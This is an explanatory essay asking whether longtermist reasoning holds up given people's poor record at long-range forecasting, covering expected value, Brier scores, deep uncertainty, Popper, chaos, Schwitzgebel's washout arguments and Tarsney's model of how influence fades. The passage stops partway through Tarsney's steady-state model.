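# Can long-term reasoning work when people predict the future badly?

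## What has to be predicted, and how far ahead

Long-term reasoning means choosing what to do now based on its effects decades, centuries or millennia later. Governments do this on a modest scale when they build sea walls or set up pension funds. Over roughly the last decade, a group of philosophers has defended a far more ambitious form, and their critics reply that people predict the future too badly for it to work. Both sides draw on older work by economists, forecasting researchers and engineers, who described the same difficulties in different terms.

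### Longtermism and ordinary planning

The ambitious form of long-term reasoning is called longtermism, the view that effects on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney applies this to most of the choices people now face, or at least to most of the important ones. In *‘Longtermism’*, MacAskill settled in 2021 on a looser definition for a popular book, under which making the far future go better is one of the key moral priorities people have today. He kept "strong longtermism" for the claim that it is *the* key priority. The dispute over prediction mostly concerns the strong claim.

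Masrani (2020), a critic, describes strong longtermism in *against longtermism* as telling people to ignore the effects of their actions over the first 100 to 1,000 years. This is stronger than the definition, under which near-term effects still count but would seldom be large enough to change which action is best.

Ordinary long-term planning differs from longtermism. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) point out in *Essays on Longtermism* that people who call for a long view on climate change or poverty usually have decades in mind, or perhaps a century, whereas longtermists look thousands or even millions of years ahead. An engineer who designs a sea wall to last until 2100 needs estimates of sea level, population and cost over a few generations, and her successors can inspect the wall and raise it. People acting today can't learn how their choices affect the year 5000 in time to adjust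 them. A person can therefore support building the sea wall while thinking longtermism hopeless, and the wall's success would be only weak evidence for longtermism.

The reason to look so far ahead is that the future may be very long. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare the 5,000 years of recorded history with the 200,000 or more years humanity has left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and with the billion or so years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

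### Expected value

Longtermists usually argue from expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a health ministry can pay for either a clinic that will certainly save 10 lives or a vaccine stockpile that will save 2,000 lives if a particular epidemic arrives and none if it doesn't. If the epidemic has a 1% chance of arriving, the stockpile has an expected value of 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 lives, twice that of the clinic. If the chance is really 0.4%, the stockpile's expected value falls to 8 lives and the clinic is the better choice. A difference of 0.6 percentage points changes which option is better, and the ministry would have to observe hundreds of similar cases to learn which estimate was right.

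Greaves and MacAskill apply the same arithmetic to the whole future. In *Summary*, a short account of their paper, Thornley gives one version of the calculation. A 0.1% chance that humanity survives another billion years, with ten billion lives in each century, comes to 100 trillion expected lives. With that many expected lives, even a slight influence on the far future looks valuable, provided somebody can tell whether the influence is good or bad.

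In these arguments, what a person ought to do depends on their evidence at the time, not on the outcome. Tarsney judges a choice by the probabilities that this evidence supports, allowing for the person's limited ability to work out what it implies. A ministry that buys the stockpile on good evidence has not chosen wrongly, even if the epidemic never comes.

### Events, trends and differences

People who call the future unpredictable may mean single events, broad trends, or the difference an action makes. Some of these are harder to predict than others, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them.

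Muehlhauser (2019) argues that some events are probably impossible for anyone to predict better than chance, such as which party will hold a majority in parliament two elections from now. His review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy.

Trends combine many events, which tends to make them easier to predict. The economist Frank Knight observed in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that a producer can foresee the wants of a multitude more accurately than one customer can foresee his own, because individual whims largely cancel out. Among the old forecasts that Muehlhauser lists, one from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, when the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Another, from 1972, put carbon dioxide in the air in 2000 at 380 parts per million, when it was about 370. But a trend can break for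 reasons that forecasters left out. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2019 handbook on planning, Marchau, Walker and colleagues describe how most studies of the Channel Tunnel overlooked cheap airlines and the way ferry operators would change their prices. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than the planners had expected.

Predicting the difference an action makes means comparing the future with the action to the future without it. People can sometimes do this even when they can't predict what will happen. A driver who fastens her seat belt doesn't know whether, when or how she will crash, but she knows that in most crashes the belt will keep her from hitting the windscreen, and that if she doesn't crash, she will have lost only a few seconds. She therefore has good reason to think the belt improves her future, even though she can predict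 almost nothing else about it.

A long-range forecast can also be fairly certain but give little help in deciding what to do this year. For example, astronomers can say with some confidence that the Sun will make the Earth too hot for complex life hundreds of millions of years from now.

The seat belt example may apply only partly to the long run. Engineers have studied a great many crashes, the benefit arrives within the lifetime of the car, and the belt almost always helps rather than harms. Someone who campaigns for a constitutional right in the hope that it will last a thousand years has much less evidence. She has to judge whether the right will survive and whether the country would have adopted it ten years later without her, in which case her campaign made only ten years' difference. Tarsney distinguishes two ways such a project can fail, and only the second is a problem about prediction.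 People may be unable to change the far future however much they know, or they may be able to change it but unable to tell the actions that help from those that do harm or nothing.

Forecasting records are less direct evidence on this than one might hope. The questions that Muehlhauser quotes from the best-known study of expert forecasters are about events and trends: whether a party will keep its majority, whether a country's growth will speed up, whether its share of spending on defence will rise, and whether a state will deploy a nuclear or biological weapon. A poor record on these questions is a reason to doubt claims about differences, since people often need to predict events and trends to work out differences, but it isn't conclusive.

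### How to score a forecast

Researchers judge forecasters partly by calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A single day's forecast shows very little about calibration, but if a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on about 80 of them, she is well calibrated at that level.

Good calibration can be easy to achieve. Muehlhauser's example is someone who says, with 50% confidence, that a fair coin will land heads. Similarly, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can give a 30% chance of rain every morning. That 30% is a base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Over the years her calibration will be excellent, but her forecasts won't help anyone decide whether to take a coat on a particular day.

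A forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones does better on the Brier score, which takes its name from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to end a dispute of more than fifty years over what makes a weather forecast good. In the version now usual for yes-or-no questions, one takes the stated probability *p*, subtracts the outcome *x* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares the result, and averages over all *n* forecasts:

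B = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

Suppose the forecaster gives Monday an 80% chance of rain and Tuesday 30%. It rains on Monday and stays dry on Tuesday. Her squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and her Brier score is their average, 0.065. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. If it had also rained on Tuesday, the second error would have been (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and her score 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50% for both days.

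A score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Saying "30%" every day in the rainy town earns about 0.21 in the long run, so a forecaster there has to beat that. In another of Muehlhauser's examples, someone who predicts that the world's population in ten years will exceed 5 billion will score very well without showing any skill. Neither measure works without a good number of forecasts that state a probability and have already come due.

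### Ten years, a hundred years, a thousand years

That last requirement is easy to meet when the forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns, is short. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues entered a team, the Good Judgment Project, in a US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament. Most of the team's forecasts had horizons of one to six months. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts included questions with horizons of up to 25 years, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published the results in 2005.

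Muehlhauser counts a forecast as long-range if it looks at least ten years ahead. Some forecasts of about that length can be studied, but many are poor evidence because old forecasts are often vague and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. People who make hundred-year forecasts don't live to see the results, and almost nobody has scored such forecasts. Tarsney, who thinks "medium-term" is a better name for the forecasts in Muehlhauser's survey, knows of no data set of forecasts with horizons longer than a century. He starts the far future at a thousand years, and nobody could assemble a record of forecasts over that span soon enough to use it. Greaves and MacAskill think their argument holds even if the far future starts at a hundred years.

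Nearly all the data on forecasting accuracy cover horizons of about ten years or less, but longtermists need to make some claims about horizons at least ten times as long. Anyone who cites forecasting records for or against them is therefore extrapolating. Accuracy is unlikely to improve at longer horizons, but the records can't show how fast it falls over centuries, or whether it falls equally fast for all kinds of predictions.

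### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and for the far future it is often unclear where to get them. In the classic account of this problem, Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, as an insurer does with house fires, and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He thought they usually cannot measure it because the situation is so nearly unique that there is no group of similar cases to count. People who cite Knight tend to leave out his further point that someone facing a single decision will put a rough number on his opinion anyway and act on it much as he would on a measured risk. An expected-value calculation can therefore always go ahead, but that doesn't show that the number used in it deserves any weight.

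Warren Walker, a policy analyst, and his colleagues later divided the range between certainty and total ignorance into finer levels. Marchau and colleagues describe the levels as follows, with everyday examples.

| Level | What planners can say about the future | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One clear enough future, much like the past | Mail delivery |
| 2 | Several futures, each with a probability | Picking a supermarket queue |
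| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | Keeping an umbrella in the car |
| 4 | Many plausible futures (4a), or only that they do not know (4b) | Whom to marry |

Level 4 is deep uncertainty, where people can list possible futures but cannot say how likely they are, or cannot even list them all. Much of this work began at RAND, whose *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also counts uncertainty as deep when the experts or the parties to a decision cannot agree on how the system works, on the probabilities, or on which outcomes would be good.

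Planners disagree about when to stop using probabilities. Marchau and colleagues report that in climate research, many people argue that uncertainty about emissions rules out reliable probabilities for the future climate. Others reply that if experts don't give probabilities, everyone else will make up worse ones. Longtermists and their critics have much the same argument about far longer periods.

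### An early statement, and five replies

In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) held that our duty is whatever action will cause the most good in the universe, so effects count however late they come. But he thought we know too little about causes to predict effects far ahead, and wrote that nobody who reasons about effects would be guided by "any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most".

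Moore thought that ignoring the far future still needed a defence, because a person who judges an act by its near effects has to assume that later effects will not reverse the balance of good and bad. He suggested that the effects of an act may shrink over time to trifling changes spread over a wide area. He admitted that he had not proved this, and that without a proof nobody has rational grounds for calling any action even probably right. On his account, ignorance of the far future is a difficulty for people who plan a month ahead as well as for longtermists.

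Later writers have responded in five main ways.

- Sceptics argue that people predict so badly beyond a few years that nobody should choose actions by their effects on the far future.
- Longtermists such as Greaves and MacAskill reply that the future is so large that even a small and doubtful influence on it can outweigh everything an action does in the near term.
- Others point out that progress may come more slowly or more quickly than forecasters expect, and conclude that planners should prepare for a wide range of dates.
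- Some philosophers argue that we have no adequate ground for judging whether the total effects of an act are better or worse than those of an alternative, a condition they call cluelessness.
- Many specialists in deep uncertainty recommend robust satisficing, which Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine as a rule for long-term policy: choose a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures, instead of the one that does best in a single forecast.

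## The case that poor prediction defeats long-term reasoning

Moore thought people knew too little about causes to forecast beyond a few centuries, which allows that they may learn more. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no amount of learning can remove one important kind of ignorance. Some recent critics of longtermism build on Popper. Others base their arguments on the instability of complex systems or on how far away the future in question is.

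### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Popper used the word "historicism" for the belief that social science should predict the course of history, and can do so by finding history's laws or trends. One of his main targets was the Marxist claim that communism had to come. Masrani (2021) quotes his refutation in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. In outline it runs:

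1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no science of history can make predictions in the way theoretical physics does, and historicism fails.

Popper called step 2 decisive. He argued informally that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because if we could, we would know it today. Masrani uses an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre to illustrate this. A woman in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, she describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents it herself. Popper admitted that this sort of reasoning is not a proof. According to the blog post *Can we predict the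 future course of history?*, he later published a proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), which is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

Under step 2, nobody can state the content of a discovery in advance, but people can still judge that a discovery of a certain kind will probably come. A doctor in 1900 could reasonably have expected somebody to find a drug for tuberculosis without any idea of streptomycin. Popper himself allowed that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and he ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. The philosopher Richard McDonough likewise holds that the argument refutes certain forms of historicism, those that claim to be scientific.

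Masrani, who was a graduate student in machine learning when he began writing on the subject, thinks longtermists are historicists in Popper's sense and confuse trends with laws. Astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because the law of gravitation will still hold then. Climate scientists rely on the greenhouse effect and on the physics of how much water vapour warm air can hold. People who forecast advanced AI have only trends, such as the growth of computing power, and trends can stop. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Masrani blames the failure of such predictions on treating population growth as a law.

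He makes the same complaint about how Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number of future lives. They multiply the number of centuries by the number of lives per century in six scenarios. The results range from 10¹⁴ lives, if humanity stays on Earth for as long as a typical mammal species lasts, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The complaint is only partly fair. No law of nature supports the probabilities of these scenarios, but Greaves and MacAskill weigh the scenarios by probability and don't claim that any trend will continue until it produces 10⁴⁵ lives.

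Chugg (2020) makes a more practical version of the argument in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*. He says that most problems arise from the solutions to earlier ones, as car accidents followed from the invention of cars. Nobody a thousand years ago could have foreseen factory farming or climate change, and anyone who now tries to name the biggest problems of the year 3000 is guessing at the side effects of solutions that nobody has found yet. He would rather people work on present problems and protect society's ability to notice and correct its mistakes.

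Chugg also distrusts the numbers used in long-term reasoning. In an early draft of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion of well-aimed grants could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%. Chugg points out that even if that figure were a hundred times smaller, AI safety would still come out more than twice as effective as a leading malaria charity, and that no one could use data to determine which figure was right.

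### Does the argument prove too much?

Max Daniel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, replied to Masrani on the Effective Altruism Forum. His main point, in Masrani's summary, is that Popper's argument would rule out planning that almost everyone accepts. The harm that warming does in 2100 will depend on what engineers learn about batteries and carbon capture and on how people adapt. Popper's argument implies that all of this is unpredictable, but hardly anybody concludes that governments should give up on climate policy. Daniel added that the critics' arguments would also prevent him from assigning probabilities to the number of guests at his Christmas party the next day.

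Masrani answers the party example in *A response to the EA forum*. He regards probabilities as tools that people may use when data or a well-tested physical theory supports them, and needn't use otherwise. A party host has data, since she knows how many people she invited and how reliable they are. He says we have neither data nor such a theory for the long-term future.

This justifies planning the party, but it only partly justifies climate policy. Planners can use physics to predict how much warming will follow from a given quantity of emissions, but not how much people will emit, which depends on inventions and politics. They therefore have to combine physical laws with guesses about society, and Daniel sees no reason why longtermists can't do the same. Chugg grants that estimates about malaria nets and estimates about AI differ in degree and not in kind, though he thinks every further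 degree should make people more sceptical.

The difference seems to be one of degree, but the sceptics still have a point. The largest estimates of the value of preventing extinction depend on two claims. The first, that nobody will be alive next century if humanity dies out in this one, requires no forecast of future discoveries. The second is that humanity has a fair chance of lasting a million years if it gets through this century. That requires a great many forecasts, because later inventions might protect people or destroy them.

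### Chaos and averages

Prediction would run into another difficulty even if people never discovered anything new. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start keeps growing until it has changed everything an observer could notice. If an error starts at size *e* and doubles every *T* days, then after *t* days it has grown to

*e* × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Suppose *T* is one day. A forecaster who makes her measurements a thousand times more precise can predict only about ten days further ahead, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. To gain another ten days, she needs another thousandfold improvement.

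Tetlock thinks human affairs behave like this. In a passage that Masrani quotes, Tetlock says there is no evidence that forecasters can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and some lucky hits, and he attributes this to "butterfly dynamics". He says nobody in 1940 could have named the winner of the 1952 American presidential election, because Dwight Eisenhower was then an unknown colonel.

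We can't predict the path a chaotic system will take, but we can often predict its averages. No forecaster can say whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon next July, yet July will almost certainly be warmer than January. How a die lands depends on tiny details of the throw, but over many throws each face comes up about a sixth of the time. Someone who loads the die can't predict the next throw but knows which faces he has made more likely, just as a driver who fastens her seat belt knows she has made injury less likely.

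Unlike the die, however, societies change. *We're really bad at guessing the future*, a post on the same forum, compares the populations of Detroit and Seattle. Detroit grew very fast once the car industry arrived, went on growing for decades, and then shrank. Boeing, the largest employer around Seattle, cut its workforce from 100,800 in 1967 to 38,690 in April 1971. Individual accidents largely cancel out in a city's population, but that didn't help anyone who expected the main industry to stay. The author chose these examples because they are striking, and many cities have grown more steadily. Still, they are a warning against relying on averages in general. A 2008 survey of climate scientists, which Masrani takes from Nate Silver, is another. In it, 94% agreed the climate was changing, but only 19% thought computer models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years ahead.

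Some philosophers use the term "epistemic diffusion" for the idea that the effects of actions become harder to predict with distance, until people know nothing about them. Chappell (2025), a philosopher who defends longtermism, replies in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that this is just one model of what people know, and that on other models they are uncertain but not completely ignorant. He would expect a global nuclear war to be more likely to harm the long-term future than to help it, and good education to be more likely to help than to harm. The mathematics of chaos doesn't contradict him, since a war might make bad outcomes more likely. But he has no thousand-year record to show that his expectations are right.

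### Schwitzgebel's washout arguments

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2025) that what we expect to happen a billion or more years from now should have no influence on our decisions. He gives several reasons, which he also explains more simply in an essay for the magazine *The Latecomer*.

One of them relies on infinity. If you raise your hand, you deflect some light, which disturbs other particles, and on some cosmological theories the disturbance spreads for ever and has infinitely many good and infinitely many bad effects. Suppose a woman gives such a theory a probability of only 0.00001. She can spend $100,000 on malaria drugs for children, with a near-term value of *m*, or use the money to burn down the house of a neighbour whose dog annoys her, with a near-term value of *n*. The expected values are:

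- Drugs: *m* + 0.00001 × (∞ − ∞)
- Arson: *n* + 0.00001 × (∞ − ∞)

Since ∞ − ∞ has no defined value, neither total has one, and the calculation gives her no reason to prefer the drugs.

If this argument works, it counts against all planning by expected value. Masrani, who makes a related argument about infinity, quotes the philosopher Mark Colyvan's example of gambles that have no defined expected value. Anyone who admits a tiny chance of playing one after dinner can no longer use expected value to compare pizza with Chinese food. People can still choose their dinner, so the problem is probably with adding up infinities rather than with looking ahead. A longtermist can avoid it by ignoring everything after the last stars have burned out. But Schwitzgebel has a good reply, which is that anyone who ignores later effects because they are unpredictable accepts that ignorance can justify a cut-off,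 and has to explain why it shouldn't come much sooner.

To show that it should, he invents arguments for conclusions that longtermists would hate. In one, humanity is bound to destroy itself within 10,000 years. A year of life on Earth is worth *X* with humans, *X*/100 if they have died out peacefully, and *X*/200 if they have died out in a catastrophe that also killed many other species. Over a billion years, dying out peacefully now would yield about 10 million *X* and carrying on until the catastrophe about 5 million *X*, so humans should stop having children.

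In the other, a nuclear war has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity but frightens the survivors into caution, which lowers the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is then 0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰, or 14.0%, against 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13.3%, without the war. Schwitzgebel offers this example to show how easily one can build such arguments and how little evidence there is to test them, not to recommend a nuclear war. The figures support his point in a way he doesn't mention, because raising the war's chance of wiping out humanity from 5% to 10% would lower the chance of survival to 13.2%, and the argument would then favor avoiding the war.

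Chappell (2022) had already rejected the idea that a nuclear war could be useful in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*. He doubts that people struggling through a nuclear winter would grow wiser, and notes that two years of COVID-19 hadn't persuaded governments to invest seriously in preventing the next pandemic. More generally, he presumes that whatever increases humanity's wealth, knowledge and ability to solve problems will make the future better unless somebody can show otherwise. In the comments, Schwitzgebel asked whether those gains hadn't made extinction more likely in the 21st century than in the 17th. Chappell agreed that some technologies bring new dangers, but thought these were special cases.

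Schwitzgebel's question seriously weakens the presumption, at least about extinction, but his argument requires more than doubt. He accepts that if people had even slightly better grounds for expecting good than harm, say 50.1% to 49.9%, the enormous stakes would revive the longtermist's argument. He therefore has to maintain either that the two sides balance exactly or that nobody should assign probabilities here at all. This wider problem of cluelessness also troubles many philosophers who don't share his conclusion.

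Finally, he grants that people can tell good actions from bad ones but argues that the benefits will almost certainly not last. Suppose an action today would create a trillion extra happy lives in a billion years if its effects lasted that long, and that they have a 10% chance of surviving each million years. The chance that they survive all 1,000 of these periods is 0.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even multiplied by a trillion lives, this gives an expected benefit of practically zero.

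The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. Schwitzgebel also works through a more optimistic case, in which humanity has a 1% chance of making itself safe and settling on good values within 10,000 years, and afterwards faces only a 1% chance of losing these gains in each million years. The chance of getting through a billion years is then about 1 in 2.3 million, and we must still multiply that by the chance that the action made any difference. He thinks the final figure would remain far too small to matter. But the two calculations differ by more than 990 orders of magnitude, and we have no observations that show which is closer to the truth.

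### Whether to guess at all

In *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2024) says he thinks people will make better decisions if they don't guess about the next billion years. He decided that his case depended on this claim after presenting these ideas to longtermist philosophers in Oxford. They had agreed that such guesses are very shaky, but thought people should make them anyway, discount them heavily, and act on whatever remained.

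Schwitzgebel's main reason is that a very weak source of evidence is likely to do more harm than good. Suppose a woman has carefully compared two options and prefers the first, then consults a horoscope. If it favours the first option, nothing changes, but if it favours the second and she follows it, she moves away from her best estimate. Even if the horoscope contained a trace of real information, an ideal reasoner would give it a tiny weight and gain only a tiny amount. A person who has bothered to read it will probably give it too much weight, especially if it favours what they already wanted. Schwitzgebel adds that the thinking takes effort, and that an expected gain of a quadrillionth of a life doesn't justify spending even a millisecond on it.

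Statisticians do something similar when they drop a weak variable from a model because estimating its effect would add more error than it removed. But they can check the shorter model against new data, which nobody can do here. The point about effort also holds only if the expected gain is tiny, which the washout arguments were supposed to prove. The point about bias depends less on those arguments. It applies wherever evidence is weak and people care a great deal about the answer, even when the horizon is shorter than a billion years.

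### Uncertainty about the model

Chappell's main reply is that a person who isn't sure which model of the future is correct must account for that uncertainty too. In an early exchange with him, Schwitzgebel had argued that if humanity runs a 1 in 100 risk of extinction every century, it won't last a million years. At that constant risk, its chance of lasting that long is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1 in 10⁴³. Chappell answered that the risk might not stay so high, since people might spread to other stars or build an AI able to protect them. Schwitzgebel then allowed that a 1% chance of lasting a million years might be reasonable, though he later added that he was still wavering. The first estimate was so small because it treated the constant risk as certain, and a little doubt about that raised the estimate by more than 40 orders of magnitude.

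Chappell concludes that one believable model with very high stakes is enough to determine the expected value. If someone is 99% confident in a model that makes the far future unimportant and 1% confident in one that makes it enormously important, the second model will determine the result unless a comparable chance of enormous harm cancels it. Tarsney likewise averages over several possible rates at which effects fade. In *X-risk agnosticism*, Chappell divides his confidence among several ways of estimating the risk of a global catastrophe this century, including humanity's record of survival and the opinions of experts. He settles on a risk of about 1%, but admits that the numbers are basically made up.

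The 1% probability in the high-stakes model still needs to be justified. Thorstad (2025), a philosopher critical of longtermism, objects in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that anybody can name a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. Most such scenarios must have tiny probabilities, because they exclude one another and their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The scenario longtermists usually rely on combines several bold claims, namely that the risk of extinction is high now, will fall within a few centuries to perhaps a ten-thousandth of its present level, and will stay there for a million years or more. Thorstad sees no reason to start by giving the whole combination a 1% probability.

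The expected length of the future depends heavily on how fast the risk of extinction falls. A reader of Chappell's post considered a risk that falls to 1/*N* in the *N*th century, and concluded that the expected value of the future would then be infinite. The total does grow without limit, but very slowly. The chance of lasting *N* centuries is 1/*N*, and adding these chances over ten million centuries gives an expected length of only about 17 centuries. Longtermists who want astronomical numbers need the risk to fall faster.

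In the comments on Thorstad's post, Chappell replied to his critic that people start from different views about what is plausible, and that the critic can't assume his own are the default. He also thinks that refusing to estimate amounts to choosing zero, when a person can often tell that some positive number would be better without knowing which. This is his best answer to Schwitzgebel's advice not to guess, and it works against anyone who treats a figure like 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ as settled. But it doesn't show that one action is better than another in the high-stakes models. If nuclear war is as likely to be the better choice as the worse one in those models, averaging over them won't help anybody choose.

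### How far ahead each argument reaches

Popper's argument applies wherever a discovery could change the outcome, which in computing may be only a few years away. If it forbids forecasting anything that new knowledge might influence, it rules out climate policy and pension planning as well as longtermism. The limits Popper placed on the argument suggest a narrower reading, under which people cannot describe future societies in detail at any distance but can still give rough probabilities and say what would follow if certain conditions held.

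How soon chaos makes prediction fail depends on the system. Forecasts of daily weather fail after a couple of weeks, and forecasts of elections and economies fail within about ten years if Tetlock is right. Forecasts of averages with stable causes may have no limit within the lifetime of anyone now alive. The argument from infinity, if it succeeds, applies to every decision, even one about this evening. Schwitzgebel's worry about bias has no definite cutoff, but it grows as the evidence gets thinner.

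Schwitzgebel's other arguments rule out much less long-term reasoning than their conclusion suggests. He thinks people should stop counting future lives at some point between a thousand and a billion years from now. He also thinks a nuclear war would plausibly be bad on balance over the next thousand years, and he supports much of what longtermists recommend, including work on the risks of AI. Thornley's calculation gave 100 trillion expected lives over a billion years. Someone who stops after a thousand years, at ten billion lives per century, can count at most 100 billion, which is a thousandth of Thornley's figure but about twelve times the number of people alive today.

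## The case that the stakes outweigh poor prediction

Greaves and MacAskill agree with the sceptics that the distant effects of an action are usually harder to predict than the near ones. They also accept that in some decisions the expected effects shrink with time until they no longer matter to the choice, which they call washing out. But their argument requires only that a society or a donor has at least one option whose expected effects don't wash out and are large enough to beat the best near-term use of the same money, so it doesn't depend on a general ability to foresee the future.

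### One good option is enough

They look for such options among persistent states, meaning conditions that the world would probably stay in for a very long time once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest case, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time. Survival is also persistent, though less so. If the world could soon end up in either state, anyone who shifts the odds has an effect that lasts as long as the state does. She only has to predict that future life will on average be worth having, not what it will be like in the year 5000.

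In "The Case for Strong Longtermism," Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their near-term benchmark, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For each long-term option, they multiply the reduction in extinction risk per $100 by the expected number of future lives. Their main estimate of that number is 10²⁴, but they also try 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, the last of which assumes humanity stays on Earth for about a million years. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points per $1 billion, or 10⁻¹² per $100, which saves 100 lives if the expected number of future lives is 10¹⁴.

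| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10²⁴ are expected | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the last column only AI beats the nets, and Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures. The margin is wide, though, since AI spending would have to be 4,000 times less effective than they suppose before the nets did more good. The evidence about asteroids is much better, but finding more of them matches the nets only if we expect about 10¹⁷ future lives, roughly a thousand times as many as in the million years on Earth. A one-in-ten-billion chance of a future in which 10²⁷ people live around the Sun would be enough to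 reach that number. The argument therefore depends on either a probability that nobody can check or a future with far more people than a long stay on Earth would provide.

### How fast influence fades

Tarsney asks how quickly our influence on the future would have to fade for the near-term option to be better. He grants longtermists the philosophical assumptions that people should have precise probabilities, add up everyone's welfare and maximise expected value. On questions of fact, he mostly chooses numbers that weaken their case.

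He considers attempts to make a persistent difference, a change that lasts in a world that would otherwise have stayed without it. The value of such an attempt depends on four things:

- importance, or how much better the world is with the change than without it
- tractability, or how far people can raise the chance of the change
- persistence, or how long the change lasts once somebody has made it
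- complement persistence, or how long the world would have gone on without it.

The campaign for a constitutional right would fail on persistence if a later government repealed the right, and on complement persistence if the country would soon have adopted it anyway. Tarsney concentrates on these two problems. Doubts about importance or tractability usually apply to near-term projects too, whereas doubts about persistence apply mainly to long-term ones and can cut an estimate by many orders of magnitude.

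He represents these doubts as nullifying events, after which it no longer matters whether the earlier action succeeded. Suppose somebody prevents a pandemic from killing everyone, but a war wipes out humanity 50,000 years later. From then on, the world is as empty as it would have been if the pandemic had killed everyone. Her success would also stop mattering if another intelligent species would otherwise have evolved and taken humanity's place. If such events happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). This shrinks future benefits exactly as an economist's discount rate does, but because the action may have stopped making a difference by then, not because later people count for less.

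Tarsney imagines a foundation with $1 million to spend. If it buys vitamin A supplements, at about $3,000 per life saved, it saves 333 lives. He counts each life saved as 30 years of healthy life and treats the total, 10,000 healthy life-years, as one unit of value. The foundation could instead fund research on preventing human extinction from causes such as new pathogens. He ignores any benefits of this research in the next thousand years and asks under what conditions its later benefits would exceed one unit.

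That depends on *p*, the amount by which the grant raises humanity's chance of surviving those thousand years. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for the whole period, they could raise the chance by at least 1%. Five billion workers would put in about 10¹⁶ hours. A grant of $1 million buys 20,000 of those hours, or two trillionths of the total, and that share of the 1% gives a *p* of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks this is far too low, because the first money spent on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the average. Other people's estimates of what such spending achieves imply values of *p* from about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁷.

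### If humanity stays on Earth

In the simpler of his two models, the steady-state model, humanity never leaves the Solar System and produces the same value *v* each year until the Earth becomes uninhabitable after *T* years. The expected value of the grant is

EV = *p* × *v* × ∫₀ᵀ *e*^(−*rt*) d*t* = (*pv*/*r*) × (1 − *e*^(−*rT*))

Tarsney sets *T* at 500 million years. Unless *r* is extremely small, the last bracket is close to 1 and the expected value is close to *pv*/*r*. He takes *v* to be 6 × 10⁵ units a year, about what the present population produces, so *pv* is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. The research is worth more than the vitamins only if *r* is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or fewer than one nullifying event every 83 million years on average. He finds this condition extremely demanding, since another intelligent species might well evolve sooner. Even if no nullifying event happened, the grant would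 be worth only six units.

More generous inputs change the result. If *p* is 10⁻¹⁰ and future people produce a hundred times as much value as we do, *pv* is 0.006, and the research is the better choice as long as *r* is below about 0.006, or one event in 170 years. The most pessimistic academic estimate of present risk that Tarsney knows of is the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% chance that humanity won't survive the century. That is 0.0069 a year, barely above the threshold.

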